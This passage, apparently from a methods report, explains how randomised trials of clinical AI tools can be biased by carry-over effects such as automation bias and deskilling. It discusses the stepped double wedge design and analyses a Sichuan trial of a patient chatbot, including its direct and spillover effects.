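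If a benefit fades, doctors may have begun to accept bad advice or to ignore good advice. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing them to find out which, because the numbers alone don't show the reason.

A negative skilling effect, often called deskilling, means that doctors have become worse at working without the AI, and a positive one means that they have learned something from it.

### The stepped double wedge

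Wang and Baiocchi randomise doctors to schedules in order to estimate all four effects. Some doctors always have the advice and some never do. Others start without it and gain it at a randomly assigned time, as in an ordinary stepped-wedge trial. The rest start with it and lose it at a randomly assigned time. The staggered starts and staggered stops are the two wedges in the name "stepped double wedge".

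The analysis compares groups of doctors within the same period, which guards against time trends. Wang and Baiocchi also derive how many doctors to put on each schedule, by minimising the worst-case total error over the four effects. For 100 doctors and five periods, their formula puts about 15 on never, 12 on always, 42 on the staggered starts and 30 on the staggered stops. The doctors available for each comparison would then be:

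| Doctors' history | Period 3 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Advice in every period so far | 29 | 12 |
| No advice so far | 37 | 15 |
| First advice in this period | 10 | 12 |
| Advice until the previous period, none now | 7 | 9 |
| Started or stopped in an earlier period | 17 | 52 |

To estimate the global effect in period 5, investigators take the average outcome of the 12 doctors who have always had the advice and subtract the average outcome of the 15 who have had no advice. For the skilling effect, they compare the nine who have just lost the advice with the same 15. The 52 doctors in the bottom row are left out of all four comparisons in period 5 because they have had some periods with advice and some without.

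### What the design costs

A simpler trial would give 50 doctors the advice throughout and give another 50 no advice. If doctors see equal numbers of patients, the standard error for the global effect in period 5 is nearly twice as large in the stepped double wedge as in the simpler trial. The stepped double wedge would need about 3.7 times as many doctors to match its precision.

The stepped double wedge removes the bias from carry-over that arises when patients are randomised, but it is less precise because it compares different doctors with each other and uses fewer of their decisions. Wang and Baiocchi simulated this trade-off for three kinds of behaviour: doctors increasingly follow the AI whether or not it is right (which they call automation bias), learn when to trust it, or ignore it because of mistakes (as in alert fatigue). The table shows how many doctors a trial needs before the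 stepped double wedge gives a smaller typical error for the global effect than randomising each decision.

| Strength of carry-over | Automation bias | Learning when to trust | Alert fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 3,678 | 1,247 | More than they tested |
| 10 points | 833 | 260 | More than they tested |
| 20 points | 175 | Better at every number tested | 5,827 |

For automation bias, a strength of 10 points means that long experience with the AI makes a doctor 10 percentage points more likely to agree with its advice. Carry-over is weaker in the alert-fatigue model because only wrong advice causes it.

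Few trials have enough clinicians for this design. The median trial in Wang and Baiocchi's review had 89 decision-makers, the Kenyan trial had 103 and the Taiwanese ECG trial had 39. The first Yale trial reached thousands of clinicians, but several of them treated each patient, so it would be hard to attribute an outcome to any one clinician's schedule. For most trials, randomising patients would therefore give an estimate closer to the true global effect, even though that estimate is biased.

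That comparison concerns only the global effect. Randomising patients cannot separate the immediate, habituation and skilling effects without further assumptions about how doctors behave. But investigators who want to know only the global effect, or whether it differs between men and women, do not need the stepped double wedge. They can randomise doctors to always or never have the advice, which avoids the bias and costs less.

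The stepped double wedge is worth using, despite its drawbacks, to measure how doctors change. Measuring whether juniors and seniors change differently would be even harder. If half of the 100 doctors were juniors, the skilling effect among juniors in period 5 would be estimated from about four who had just lost the advice and seven who had never had it.

### How carry-over can shrink a subgroup difference

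Wang and Baiocchi's formulas are for average effects, but the automation-bias formula also shows what can happen to subgroups. In this model, each decision has two options, one of which is right. Let a be the AI's accuracy in a subgroup. Seeing the AI's advice raises the probability that a doctor agrees with it by b at first, and by a further c after long experience. Agreeing helps when the AI is right and hurts when it is wrong, so the share of correct decisions changes by 2a − 1 times the rise in agreement.

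If doctors have the advice for every patient, the long-run effect is

(2a − 1)(b + c)

If they have it for a random half, they build up only half of the carry-over, and the trial measures

(2a − 1)(b + c/2)

The table below gives a hypothetical example in which b is 0.1 and c is 0.2. In this example, doctors agree with the AI 70% of the time before they see its advice. After long experience with advice for every patient, they always follow it.

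| AI's accuracy in the subgroup | Doctors right without advice | Right with it, if all patients have it | Right with it, if half have it | True effect | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 90% | 82% | +0.24 | +0.16 |
| 60% | 54% | 60% | 58% | +0.06 | +0.04 |
| 40% | 46% | 40% | 42% | −0.06 | −0.04 |

The gap between the first two subgroups shrinks from 0.18 to 0.12, so a trial needs 2.25 times as many patients to detect it. In the third subgroup, where the AI is wrong more often than right, the trial understates the harm. Its safety board would see four extra wrong decisions per 100 patients, but a hospital that adopted the AI would eventually see six.

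Unassisted decisions do not change in this model. The measured effects are too small only because doctors in the trial have had half as much exposure. Comparing the care of control patients with the care patients received before the trial would therefore not reveal the problem.

A short trial can also miss carry-over, whether it randomises doctors or patients. Suppose exposure builds up gradually, with each new patient counting for a tenth of the doctor's current impression. Over 28 decisions per doctor, the median in Wang and Baiocchi's review, the average effect measured in the first subgroup would be about 0.19 if the trial randomised doctors and about 0.13 if it randomised patients, compared with a long-run effect of 0.24.

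Subgroup differences do not always shrink. If doctors learn when to trust the AI, the formula for the long-run effect becomes (2a − 1)b + c. With the same numbers, the long-run effects in the first two subgroups are 0.28 and 0.22. Randomising patients would give 0.18 and 0.12, which are both too low but still differ by the correct amount, 0.06.

The error can be worse if some doctors change more than others. Suppose the AI is 80% accurate and doctors follow the automation-bias model. Junior doctors start cautiously and come to rely on the AI (b = 0.1, c = 0.3), while senior doctors settle into a fixed habit immediately (b = 0.3, c = 0). The true effect is 0.24 for juniors and 0.18 for seniors, but a trial that randomised patients would measure 0.15 for juniors and 0.18 for seniors. It would wrongly show a larger effect for seniors, and enrolling more patients would not correct this.

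Silent scores are a partial remedy because investigators can use them to measure how often doctors agree with the AI in both arms. Wang and Baiocchi define an effect among decisions in which the advice changes the doctor's mind. It equals the overall effect divided by the rise in agreement, provided that seeing the advice never pushes a doctor away from it. In the 90% subgroup, this is 0.24/0.3 = 0.8 with full exposure and 0.16/0.2 = 0.8 with half. Under automation bias, a patient-randomised trial can therefore still correctly estimate how much good or harm each changed decision does in a subgroup, but not how many decisions will change once the AI is in full use.

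### An AI that was worse in complex cases

Accuracy can differ this much between real patients. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a system that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. On the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations scored better overall than the treating doctors' decisions. But by two of the four definitions of complexity tried, the system compared significantly less well with the doctors in complex cases, where its estimated performance was below theirs.

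They then asked 228 critical-care physicians to treat up to six complex cases on paper. Always following the system's single recommendation would have given the best treatment in 31.8% of decisions, whereas physicians without advice chose the best treatment 47.1% of the time. If advice simply replaced judgement, showing physicians the recommendation would therefore be expected to make their choices worse. Physicians who saw it chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, although the improvement over no advice was not statistically significant (p = 0.077).

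Physicians moved towards the recommended treatment about as much when it was poor as when it was good, as the automation-bias model assumes. But they also often turned poor advice into a better plan close to the recommended one, which is impossible in a model with only two options. The experiment took a median of 18 minutes, so it cannot show whether physicians would still correct the AI after months of use.

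### Does carry-over happen in practice?

There is little direct evidence of how doctors change with repeated use of an algorithm, partly because few investigators have looked for it. Of the 274 trials in Wang and Baiocchi's review, only 51 (19%) examined whether the algorithm's effect changed with repeated use or persisted after the algorithm was removed.

Older trials of other treatments suggest how often control patients receive the treatment being tested, a problem known as contamination. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* (Magill, Knight and colleagues, 2019) covers 234 mental-health trials that discussed it. In the 23 trials that measured contamination as a yes-or-no outcome, a median of 13% of control participants had received the active treatment, and the middle half of the trials ranged from 5% to 33%. Investigators most often attributed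 contamination to staff who treated both arms and to conversations between people in different arms.

If 13% of control patients received the full benefit, the measured effect would shrink by 13%, and a trial would need about a third more patients. A 13% loss is below the 18% at which randomising clinicians would have become the better way to detect an average effect in the Kenyan trial. If 33% of control patients received the full benefit, randomising clinicians would clearly be better.

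Magill and colleagues also found four trials that had randomised some participants individually and others in clusters. If spillover were important, the individually randomised participants should have shown smaller effects. Their effects were smaller for only 8 of 21 outcomes, with one tie. This is no sign of important spillover, but it could easily go undetected in only four trials, and bias in the clustered parts could have hidden it.

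The comparison with AI is loose in any case. A control patient can receive a whole course of therapy by mistake, whereas a doctor can carry over only what they remember from the AI's advice about other patients. Many of the mental-health figures also include patients who found the treatment elsewhere. Similarly, clinicians in the control arm of an AI trial may use a chatbot without permission. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists such use among the threats to a trial, and randomising clinicians does not prevent it.

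The best-known evidence that doctors change comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible polyps on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of deskilling. In it, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it. The 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 after. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

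Deskilling would make a patient-randomised trial overstate the benefit of AI. Suppose endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before using AI and find them in 30% with it, a gain of 1.6 points. If their unaided detection rate has meanwhile dropped to 22.4%, the trial will show a gain of 7.6 points, because the same endoscopists examine the control patients. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that randomised trials found more adenomas with AI, while later studies of routine practice have questioned the benefit. Deskilling during the trials is one possible explanation, but routine use differs from a trial in many other ways.

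The Polish study was not randomised, and each period lasted three months, so a change in patients or the season could explain some or all of the fall. A stepped double wedge would be a fairer test, because doctors would lose the AI at random times and investigators would compare them with colleagues who had never used it. Carry-over does not always occur. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a field trial of a chatbot for hospital patients, found no spillover within physicians.

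### Where the design does not fit

The formulas come from three deliberately simple models. All three assume that using the AI does not change how well doctors decide without its advice, which rules out the deskilling that the Polish study suggests. The alert-fatigue model also assumes that doctors learn whether the AI was right before they see the next patient. That may be realistic for some blood tests, but not for a cancer that appears two years later.

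The stepped double wedge does not depend on these models, but it assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial. If the software changed, the effect could be mistaken for a change in the doctors. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the model version for this reason. Wang and Baiocchi concede that large language models fit their framework poorly, because their answers are free text, depend on what the doctor types and may adapt to the user. A tool like the Kenyan AI Consult would therefore be hard to study this way.

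The design also assumes that doctors do not influence each other. A doctor who has just lost access to the AI can ask a colleague who still has it, and two doctors who follow its advice may compete for the same intensive-care bed. Wang and Baiocchi suggest giving a whole hospital the same schedule when such influence is likely. But a five-period trial has ten schedules, so even the Chinese stroke trial, with 77 hospitals, would have fewer than eight hospitals per schedule on average.

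## A patient chatbot in a Chinese hospital: randomising doctors first, then patients

A simpler design than the stepped double wedge can show whether spillover occurs. In this design, some doctors treat patients from both arms, and others treat only patients without access to the AI. *Directional AI Advice* reports a trial of this kind at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China. The AI was a chatbot to which patients could describe their symptoms before an outpatient visit.

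### Three groups of patients

The investigators first randomised 179 physicians, two thirds to an exposed group and one third to an unexposed group. Whenever a patient booked online with an exposed physician, chance then decided whether the patient received a link to the chatbot. This two-layer randomisation produced three groups:

| Group | Physicians | Access to the chatbot | Completed visits |
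|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 117 exposed | Yes | 5,828 |
| Control | The same 117 | No | 5,838 |
| Unexposed | 62 unexposed | No | 6,010 |

Comparing the treatment and control groups gives the direct effect of access, because both groups saw the same physicians. Comparing the control and unexposed groups gives the spillover, because neither group had access but the control patients' physicians were also seeing patients who did.

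The trial ran from 2 June to 3 July 2025 and left out patients who walked in without booking, about a third of the total. The investigators did not tell the physicians about it. The chatbot usually attached warnings when it discussed medicines, but it recommended diagnostic tests without any caution 94.5% of the time. Patients' care moved in the same direction:

| Outcome | Average in both arms | Effect of offering access (points) | Effect on users (points) |
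|---|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | 87% | −4.6 (−5.8 to −3.4) | −26.7 (−34.0 to −19.4) |
| Any diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 (1.1 to 4.3) | +16.1 (7.1 to 25.1) |
| Return within two weeks | 16% | −1.2 (−2.6 to 0.2) | −7.0 (−14.8 to 0.8) |

These are changes in care rather than in health. Chinese hospitals are known to overprescribe, so some of the missing prescriptions were probably unnecessary, but the trial cannot show how many.

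### Offering the chatbot and using it

Patients used the chatbot before only 998 of the 5,828 visits for which they had access (17.1%). The effect of offering access is an average over users and non-users. If the offer changes nothing for non-users, the whole effect must come from the users:

effect on users = effect of offering access / share who use it = −4.6/0.171 ≈ −27 points

*Detecting Heterogeneous Treatment Effect with Instrumental Variables* (Johnson, Cao and Kang, 2019) sets out the assumptions behind this calculation. The most doubtful one here is the exclusion restriction, the assumption that the offer affects patients only through their use of the chatbot. The hospital also sent patients in the treatment group a message encouraging them to use it. Some may have ignored the link but been prompted by the message to prepare questions for their physician or ask a different chatbot.

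*Noncompliance in randomized control trials without exclusion restrictions* (2019) shows that low take-up magnifies the resulting error. If the offer lowered prescribing by 1 point among non-users, the true effect on users would be (−4.6 + 0.83)/0.171, or −22 points. Ignoring this 1-point effect would exaggerate the effect on users by almost 5 points.

A fall of 27 points is very large for a chatbot conversation, especially as about four in five conversations consisted of one question and one reply. The investigators could partly check the exclusion restriction by looking at older patients. Take-up fell by about half a percentage point with each year of age, which implies that only around 2% of 75-year-olds used the chatbot. If the offer also reduced their prescriptions by several points, something other than using the chatbot must have been responsible. However, the article gives no results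 by patient age.

The estimate for offering access does not depend on that assumption, and a hospital should use it when deciding whether to send out links. The estimate for users is more relevant to a future in which most patients consult a chatbot. But it describes people who chose to use one in 2025, and those who start later may respond differently.

### Which physicians changed their care

After the trial, the investigators asked physicians whether medical knowledge that patients get elsewhere is helpful, and whether patients should closely follow physicians' recommendations. They also used records from January to May 2025 to identify physicians who prescribed certain medicines more than the median for their department. The table shows the effect of offering access, in percentage points:

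| Physicians compared | Outcome | Effect in each group | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very open to patients' knowledge, and others | Any prescription | −10.4 and −3.5 | −6.9 (−10.2 to −3.6) |
| | Any test | +9.4 and +0.7 | +8.7 (4.6 to 12.8) |
| Strong believers in physicians' authority, and others | Any prescription | −3.2 and −6.8 | +3.6 (0.5 to 6.7) |
| | Any test | +1.5 and +4.6 | −3.1 (−7.0 to 0.8) |
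| Heavy and light prescribers of traditional Chinese medicine | Traditional Chinese medicine | −2.8 and −0.5 | −2.3 (−4.7 to 0.1) |
| Heavy and light prescribers of antibiotics | Antibiotics | −2.2 and −0.3 | −1.9 (−3.7 to −0.1) |

The investigators describe the effects as largely absent among physicians who emphasise authority. That is fair for testing but not for prescribing, which still fell by about 3 points among these physicians.

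The difference by openness is the most convincing. The estimates imply that open physicians handled about a fifth of the visits, so probably only 20 or so of the 117 exposed physicians were open. The published standard errors for these comparisons do not allow for differences between physicians of the same type. But even if the chatbot's effect varied between them with a standard deviation of 5 points, the P value for prescribing would still be about 0.001.

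The timing of the survey is a bigger problem, because several good conversations with well-prepared patients might have just made a physician more open. Openness could then be partly a result of the chatbot's effect rather than a reason for it. The unexposed physicians answered the same survey, so comparing the share of open physicians in the two groups would help show whether this happened.

The results for heavy prescribers don't have this problem, because the prescribing records predate the trial. But the drop may be larger for them only because it is measured in percentage points. Offering access to the chatbot cut prescriptions of traditional Chinese medicine by about 12% in relative terms. If heavy prescribers gave it to 27% of patients and light prescribers to 9%, a uniform 12% cut would lower these rates by 3.2 and 1.1 percentage points. The difference of 2.1 points is close to the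 trial's 2.3.

The trial's public registration, *Generative AI in Outpatient Healthcare* (Chen, 2025), lists prescriptions and tests as outcomes but lists no subgroups. It describes a planned two-week trial with 210 physicians. The article reports 18 interaction tests, eight of them significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about one, so at least some of these differences are probably real, although the tests overlap.

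### How unequal take-up creates subgroup differences

The article shows who used the chatbot but does not compare its effect between groups of patients. After adjustment for other characteristics, take-up was 5.5 points higher among men than women (3.1 to 7.9) and 6.6 points higher among formally employed patients than those in the "other" occupational category (3.9 to 9.3). It was also higher among younger patients and first-time visitors.

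Unequal take-up can produce a subgroup effect even if the chatbot affects every user the same way. The table below assumes that using it lowers prescribing by 27 points in everyone. The take-up rates are approximate and come from the article's estimates for age and sex.

| Patients | Share who use the chatbot | Effect on users | Effect of offering access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 25% | −27 points | −6.8 points |
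| Aged 60 | 10% | −27 points | −2.7 points |
| Men | 22% | −27 points | −5.9 points |
| Women | 14% | −27 points | −3.8 points |

An interaction test could correctly detect a larger effect of offering access in younger patients. That result would not show that the chatbot works differently in older patients, who may only need help opening it.

Offering access can also have the same effect in two subgroups even when use affects them differently. If the offer lowered prescribing by 4 points at both ages, the effect on users would be a drop of 16 points at age 30 and 40 points at age 60. *Heterogeneous causal effects with imperfect compliance* (2019) simulated this situation, and a method that estimated only the effect of the offer failed to find the subgroups.

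Investigators can separate the two explanations by dividing the offer's effect in each subgroup by that subgroup's take-up, as Johnson and colleagues describe. This requires the exclusion restriction to hold in every subgroup, and the estimates are very imprecise for small groups with low take-up. At 10% take-up, the standard error of the effect on users is ten times that of the effect of the offer.

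The same issue arises with tools for clinicians. If junior doctors open an AI's advice for 60% of their patients and senior doctors for 20%, the juniors' patients may benefit more even if the advice is equally useful to both groups of doctors. Logging each use takes little effort and lets investigators tell whether a difference in benefit comes from how often doctors open the advice or from how useful it is when they do.

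### The test for spillover

The investigators found no significant difference between control and unexposed patients in prescribing, testing or return visits. Any gap between exposed and unexposed physicians also disappeared once the trial ended. The investigators conclude that physicians did not change how they treated patients without access to the chatbot.

The article plots the spillover estimates week by week but gives no single estimate or confidence interval for the month. A rough calculation from the sample sizes suggests that, if visits were independent, the 95% margin of error for the whole month would be about ±1.1 points for prescribing and ±1.5 points for testing. But physicians were randomly assigned to these two groups, so differences between physicians add uncertainty. With an intracluster correlation of 0.05, the margins would be ±2.4 and ±3.2 points. The actual margins are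 probably between these figures, because the analysis also used each physician's earlier records. For a single week, the margin for prescribing would be at least ±3 points.

Half of the exposed physicians' patients had access, which lowered prescribing to them by 4.6 points, or about 2.3 points averaged across all of these physicians' patients. If the physicians had adjusted to that average and treated everyone alike, spillover would have lowered prescribing to control patients by about 2.3 points. The trial provides some evidence against a spillover that large, but little against one of 1 point. With a 1-point spillover, the true direct effect on prescribing would be −5.6 points, and the trial would have underestimated it by 18%.

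An average spillover near zero could also hide spillover among some physicians. If only the open physicians adjusted fully, prescribing for their control patients would fall by about 5 points, but the average over all control patients would fall by only about 1.

Exposure was also low. Patients had used the chatbot before 8.6% of the exposed physicians' visits in the trial, or eight or nine visits per physician over the month. The unexposed physicians also saw some patients who had used AI, so the difference in exposure between the groups was small. In the survey, unexposed physicians estimated that 16% of their patients had used an AI tool before the visit, compared with 25% among exposed physicians.

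Exposure is probably much higher now. The Chinese newspaper article *先问AI再看医生* ("Ask AI first, then see the doctor", 经济观察报, 2026) cites an August 2026 survey of 1,333 people. Of these, 92% had used AI to look up an illness or get advice on care, and 70% discussed AI advice with their doctors. People who answer such surveys may use AI more than the mostly rural patients in Sichuan. But physicians who hear AI advice from most of their patients could change in ways that would not show up after eight or nine conversations.

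### Tools for patients and tools for doctors

Despite these limits, the trial supports randomising individual patients when patients use the AI. The chatbot advised each patient about their own symptoms, and the link expired after the visit. The physician learned of the advice only if the patient mentioned it, and had no reason to apply it to the next patient.

Patients can still carry what they learned from the chatbot into later visits. The trial randomised appointments, so the same patient could have access before one visit and be a control at the next. The investigators checked for this by analysing only each patient's first visit during the trial. In that analysis, access lowered prescribing by 3.7 points and raised testing by 3.6, so the main results do not depend on repeat visits. Assigning each patient once for the whole trial would avoid this carryover.

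The trial is much weaker evidence about AI that doctors use. In a patient-randomised trial of such a tool, doctors would get advice on half of their patients, nearly six times the exposure that doctors had in Sichuan. The advice would also address them directly, possibly for a year instead of a month, so carry-over would have much more chance to build up.

### What the extra layer costs

The 62 unexposed physicians and their 6,010 visits made up about a third of the trial but contributed nothing to the comparison between treatment and control patients. If the investigators had exposed all 179 physicians, the standard error of the direct effect would have been about 19% smaller.

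Testing for spillover accurately requires a far larger trial. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (Jiang, Imai and Malani, 2020) gives formulas for the number of clusters, here physicians, that a two-layer trial needs. The table shows roughly how many physicians are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a spillover on prescribing, if two thirds of them are exposed and each has as many visits as in Sichuan. The middle column assumes that adjusting for earlier records removes about nine tenths of the lasting differences between physicians.

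| Fall in prescribing to control patients | With earlier records (intracluster correlation 0.005) | Without them (0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 points | 120 physicians, 12,000 visits | 420 physicians, 41,000 visits |
| 1 point | 650 physicians, 64,000 visits | 2,200 physicians, 218,000 visits |

Doubling the visits per physician in the bottom right-hand cell would reduce the number of physicians needed by only about a tenth. Testing whether spillover differs between open and other physicians would take about seven times as many physicians as detecting an average spillover of the same size, because open physicians handled only about a fifth of visits.

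Investigators can make spillover easier to detect by offering access to more of each exposed physician's patients. Jiang and colleagues describe a trial in 436 Indian villages that offered health insurance to 90%, 70% or 50% of households, depending on the village. If 90% of the exposed physicians' patients in Sichuan had had access, instead of 50%, the largest likely spillover would have risen from 2.3 to about 4.1 points. But only a tenth of those patients would have been controls, so the variance of the estimated direct effect would have been 2.8 times as large.
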